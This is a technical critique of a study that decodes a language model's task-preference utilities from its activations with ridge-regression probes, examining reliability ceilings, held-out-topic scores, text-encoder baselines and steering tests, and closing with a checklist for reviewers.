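The tasks are prompts from five public collections, which include ordinary user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. The researchers showed the language model two tasks, told it to choose one and complete it, and recorded the choice. They use a simplified Thurstonian model in which each task has a utility μ but no standard deviation of its own, so the probability of choosing task $i$ over task $j$ is $\Phi(\mu_i-\mu_j)$. If two utilities differ by 1, the language model picks the task with the higher utility 84% of the time, and if they differ by 2, it does so 98% of the time.

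If $n_{ij}$ is the number of times the model chose $i$ over $j$, the fitted utilities are the ones that maximise

$$\sum_{i\ne j} n_{ij}\,\log\Phi(\mu_i-\mu_j)$$

Ten thousand tasks form about 50 million pairs, so most pairs are never compared. The write-up's selection method, taken from Mazeika and colleagues, favours tasks with few comparisons so far and pairs whose current utilities are close. Close pairs are more informative because the outcome is almost certain in advance when the utilities differ by 3. Each task took part in about 15 comparisons.

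The researchers ran each task through the model by itself, without asking it to choose. They saved the activation at the boundary between the user's turn and the model's turn, at layer 31 of 62 in the write-up and layer 32 in the paper, and fitted a ridge regression from activations to utilities. The probe therefore predicts a choice by comparing two values that it decoded separately. Running the tasks this way also keeps quirks of the choice prompt out of the activations.

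### Noise in the utilities

In the write-up, three repeat measurements with new random seeds gave utilities that correlated at 0.94 with the original ones. With a reliability of 0.94, even a perfect probe would reach a correlation of only about 0.97. Correcting the probe's observed correlation of 0.86 for attenuation gives $0.86/\sqrt{0.94} = 0.89$. The decoded values miss about 26% of the variance in the measured utilities and would still miss about 21% of the repeatable part, so noise explains little of the shortfall.

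The correction assumes that the test utilities, which come from a separate run on new tasks, were as reliable as the original ones. It also counts any effect of the choice prompt's wording as signal, because the repeats changed the seeds but not the wording. Gilg and colleagues later added "You are a helpful assistant." to the prompt for 200 tasks, and the resulting utilities correlated at 0.975 with the earlier ones. That is reassuring, although rewriting the choice prompt would be a harder test. There is no comparable figure for Qwen, but an observed correlation of 0.943 implies a reliability of at least about $0.943^2 = 0.89$.

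A single reliability figure can also hide much noisier utilities in some topics. Repeating the analysis on another model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave a correlation of 0.915 overall but poor scores on safety topics. The model refused about 35% of the harmful requests and 34% of the security and legal tasks. Surprisingly, the probe did better on safety topics when its training data left them out. The write-up suggests that refusals distort the utilities for these topics, so training on them adds noise. This is plausible, because ridge regression gives a badly measured task as much weight as a well-measured one. Repeating the measurement and computing the reliability within each topic would test this explanation.

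The effect on the ceiling could be large. Suppose the measured utilities have a total variance of 1, of which 0.06 is error, and the true utilities within one topic have a variance of 0.30. Reliability within that topic is then 0.83. If refusals remove 35% of the comparisons, the error variance rises to about 0.09 and reliability falls to 0.76, so a perfect probe would have a correlation of 0.87 within the topic.

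### What holding out topics does to the score

Both versions fitted the test utilities to a separate set of choices. If training and test tasks had appeared in the same comparisons, one noisy choice could have raised one utility and lowered the other, correlating the errors in the training and test utilities. Each task also has only one row, so the probe can't gain from memorising paraphrases. The collections may still contain near-duplicates, and neither version reports a search for them.

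Holding out a whole topic removes most such duplicates and tests a stronger claim. Gilg and colleagues trained on 13 topics, predicted the fourteenth, and repeated this for every topic. The correlation fell from 0.867 to 0.834 for Gemma and from 0.943 to 0.872 for Qwen. Based on the squared correlations, the unexplained share of the variance rose from 25% to 30% for Gemma, but from 11% to 24% for Qwen. Much of Qwen's lead under the random split therefore came from having the same topics in the training and test data.

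The researchers pooled the predictions for all topics before computing the correlation. In their results, Gemma usually chose mathematics and fiction and avoided harmful requests, so a probe can get a high pooled correlation by predicting each topic's average correctly. The table shows how low the correlation within topics could be if the pooled predictions are calibrated and all the predicted topic averages are right.

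| Share of utility variance between topics | Gemma, pooled 0.834 | Qwen, pooled 0.872 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| 60% | 0.49 | 0.63 |

Neither version reports this share. Pooling also has an opposite effect, because leaving out a highly valued topic lowers the training mean. But with 14 topics of equal size, the mean moves by a fourteenth of the distance between that topic's mean and the mean of the others, so this hardly matters for a probe that predicts well.

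Placing a held-out topic correctly is still an achievement, but some of the topics are closely related. For example, when harmful requests are held out, the training data still includes security and legal tasks.

An appendix to the paper shows why the random split wasn't enough. The researchers fitted a probe to Gemma's activations, removed its direction from them, fitted a new probe to what remained, and repeated the process. On held-out tasks from familiar topics, the correlation between predicted and actual utilities barely fell. When they held out one topic at a time and averaged the correlations within topics, it dropped sharply after the first removal. So the activations contain several directions that predict utilities under a random split, but only the first predicts them well on new topics.

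The choice of layer and token probably added little to the scores. With 1,000 test tasks, a correlation of 0.867 has a standard error of about 0.008, and the three token positions at the turn boundary differed by less than 0.01 on Gemma. The paper's layer sweep differs more from its headline result, giving 0.825 for the same layer and token. The main text describes a test set of 1,000 tasks and an appendix describes a pool of 4,000, so the two figures may come from different data.

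### Why 0.86 came with 77% accuracy

For normally distributed values, a correlation of 0.86 corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 83%. The write-up reports 77%, and two features of the measurement can explain the gap.

The first is noise in single choices. According to the write-up, even the fitted utilities agree with only about 87% of the choices. In the Thurstonian model, a choice depends on the utility gap plus random noise, and 87% agreement means that the gap correlates at 0.918 with that sum. The probe's correlation with the sum is then $0.86 \times 0.918 = 0.79$, which corresponds to an accuracy of 79%. (Treating the probe's mistakes and the model's inconsistent choices as independent would give 74%. That is too low, because both occur mainly on close pairs.)

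The remaining two points could come from the selection of pairs. The write-up may have scored the probe on the pairs it had selected for measurement, whose utilities were closer together than those of random pairs. If the gaps in utility were typically 15% smaller, accuracy would fall from 79% to 77%. With perfectly consistent choices, the gaps would have to be about a third smaller to produce 77%.

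The two scores are therefore compatible, and 77% should be compared with a maximum of about 87%. A later test in the write-up shows a similar gap, with a correlation of 0.63 but an accuracy of 66% instead of the 72% that normal theory predicts.

Both versions use correlation as their main score, chosen in the write-up because it ignores scale and offset. Neither version reports an $R^2$ for the decoded utilities or the slope of true on decoded values, so readers can't tell how strongly the probe shrinks the utilities. The correlation implies only that $R^2$ is at most 0.75 for Gemma on the paper's held-out tasks.

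### A baseline that improved after publication

A probe could predict utilities just by recognising a task's topic, since a model that prefers mathematics will assign high utility to most mathematical tasks. The write-up tests this by fitting the same kind of probe to a small sentence encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and to the pre-trained version of Gemma, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

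| Source of the vectors | Correlation with topics held out |
|---|---|
| Gemma, trained as an assistant | 0.82 |
| Gemma, pre-trained only | 0.63 |
| Small sentence encoder | 0.35 |

The write-up concluded that the meaning of a task explains some, but not most, of the preferences. A reader objected that an encoder with 22 million parameters wasn't a fair baseline and suggested Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which is several hundred times larger. The author tried it and replied that it scored almost as high as the pre-trained model.

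Measured in squared correlations with a ceiling of 1, the probe closes 63% of the gap between the small encoder and the ceiling, but 46% of the gap if the baseline is instead one with a correlation of 0.63.

The comparison with pre-trained Gemma has a different weakness. For that model, the activation came from the last token of the prompt, because pre-training doesn't teach a model what a turn boundary is. The author conceded to the same reader that training as an assistant may teach a model to gather information at the boundary. If so, the gap between 0.82 and 0.63 would partly reflect where the information is stored rather than whether the model values anything.

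Gilg and colleagues made the large encoder their standard baseline. In the final comparison, in the appendix, the probe beats the encoder on correlation and pairwise accuracy for both Gemma and Qwen. The probe's lead grows when topics are held out, as one would expect if the encoder relies more on topic than the probe does. The encoder's scores appear only in a chart, so the share of headroom is hard to calculate.

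The encoder is a strong baseline, since it separated matched harmful and harmless requests better than the probe did using the activation from the end of the user's turn. But it is much smaller than the models under study, so part of the probe's lead could come from the models' better understanding of the tasks. The reader proposed checking this by decoding one model's preferences from another model's activations. If Gemma's preferences are easier to decode from Gemma's activations than from those of an equally capable model, general understanding can't be the whole explanation. The author was interested but warned that models have similar preferences, which makes the result hard to interpret. The paper doesn't include this test.

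### Tests that go beyond decoding

The researchers also changed Gemma's preferences with prompts such as "You hate cheese" while keeping the tasks the same. They compared the change in how often Gemma chose a task with the change in that task's decoded value. On tasks about the subject of the prompt, the two changes correlated at 0.95.

That figure needs the same scrutiny as a pooled score, because half of the prompts created a liking and half created a dislike. Suppose both measures change by +1 on average after a positive prompt and by −1 after a negative one, with unrelated scatter that has a standard deviation of 0.23. They would correlate at 0.95 even if the decoded values contained only the direction of the change.

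Other versions of the test are harder to pass in this way. New utilities fitted under each prompt correlated at only 0.11 with the default ones, but the original probe, applied to activations under the new prompts, predicted the new utilities at 0.63. In another test, two ten-sentence biographies differed in one sentence, which gave the model either an interest or a dislike. In 36 of 40 comparisons between the two versions, the decoded value of the matching task rose more than that of any other task out of 50.

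Gilg and colleagues also told the models to play characters. By default, the probe on Gemma rated harmful requests 4.52 points below matched harmless ones. When Gemma played an evil character, the probe rated them 1.15 points above. The encoder's gap shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but didn't reverse. The probe's gap reversed only on Gemma, and only at the end of a reply the researchers had written for the model. On Qwen, and at the end of the user's turn, the gap shrank without changing sign.

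To test whether the probe's direction affects choices, the researchers added it to the activations at one task's tokens and subtracted it at the other's. In the write-up, this shifted choices by about 17 percentage points on pairs where Gemma had no firm preference. In the paper, steering at layer 23 moved the probability of choosing the steered task from about 0.01 to 0.99. A random direction had no effect in either version.

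A ten-pair pilot on Qwen gave a swing of only 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma, although the utilities were easier to decode from Qwen. Removing the direction from Gemma's activations left the model's usual choice unchanged in 98% to 99% of pairs.

### Which controls the study reports

| Check | Write-up | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated measurement of utilities | Yes, 0.94 | With an added sentence, 0.975 on 200 tasks |
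| Reliability within each topic | No | No |
| Separate measurement of test tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Held-out topics | Yes | Yes, pooled |
| Scores within topics | In a chart | Averaged, in one experiment |
| R² or calibration slope | No | No |
| Shuffled utilities | No | No |
| Untrained network | No | No |
| Text encoder | Small one, then a large one in the comments | Large one |
| Shifted preferences | Yes | Yes |
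| Steering, with a random direction as control | Yes | Yes |

The most useful missing results are the correlation within held-out topics and the encoder's exact scores. An ordinary shuffle would add little to the main result. With 2,000 independent test tasks, shuffled utilities would give correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so chance can't produce the reported correlation of 0.86. A shuffle within topics would be more useful than an ordinary one. An untrained network would probably do worse than the large encoder, since utilities depend on what a task means.

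### A checklist for reviewers

1. **Target.** Look for the correlation between two independent measurements of the test targets, and find out what changed between them. Ask for it by topic if refusals or missing answers are common.
2. **Ceiling.** Compare the score with the highest value that this reliability allows, and keep the uncorrected score next to the corrected one.
3. **Split.** List what the rows share (item, template, topic, source). Whatever the claim calls new must be absent from the training data. Ask whether anyone searched for near-duplicates.
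4. **Choices.** Check that the researchers picked the layer, token position and λ without using the test targets.
5. **Size of errors.** Ask for $R^2$, a correlation, the typical error in the target's units and the slope of true on decoded values.
6. **Groups.** Ask for the correlation within topics or sources and the share of the target's variance that lies between them. Be suspicious of a pooled score on its own.
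7. **Pairs.** If the paper reports pairwise accuracy, find out how it selected the pairs, whether it scored single choices or fitted values, and what the maximum was.
8. **Shuffles.** Look for a control that shuffles whole items and repeats every choice of layer and λ. A second shuffle within topics shows what the probe gains from recognising them.
9. **Untrained network.** Check that it had its own λ and layer, and that the paper reports several seeds.
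10. **Input-only baselines.** Ask for the strongest text baseline that fits the claim, on the same splits and with its scores in numbers.
11. **Error bars.** Check that they treat items as the independent units, or topics if the claim is about new topics.
12. **Use by the network.** If the paper claims that the network uses the decoded value, look for an intervention with a random direction as control, in every model that the claim covers.
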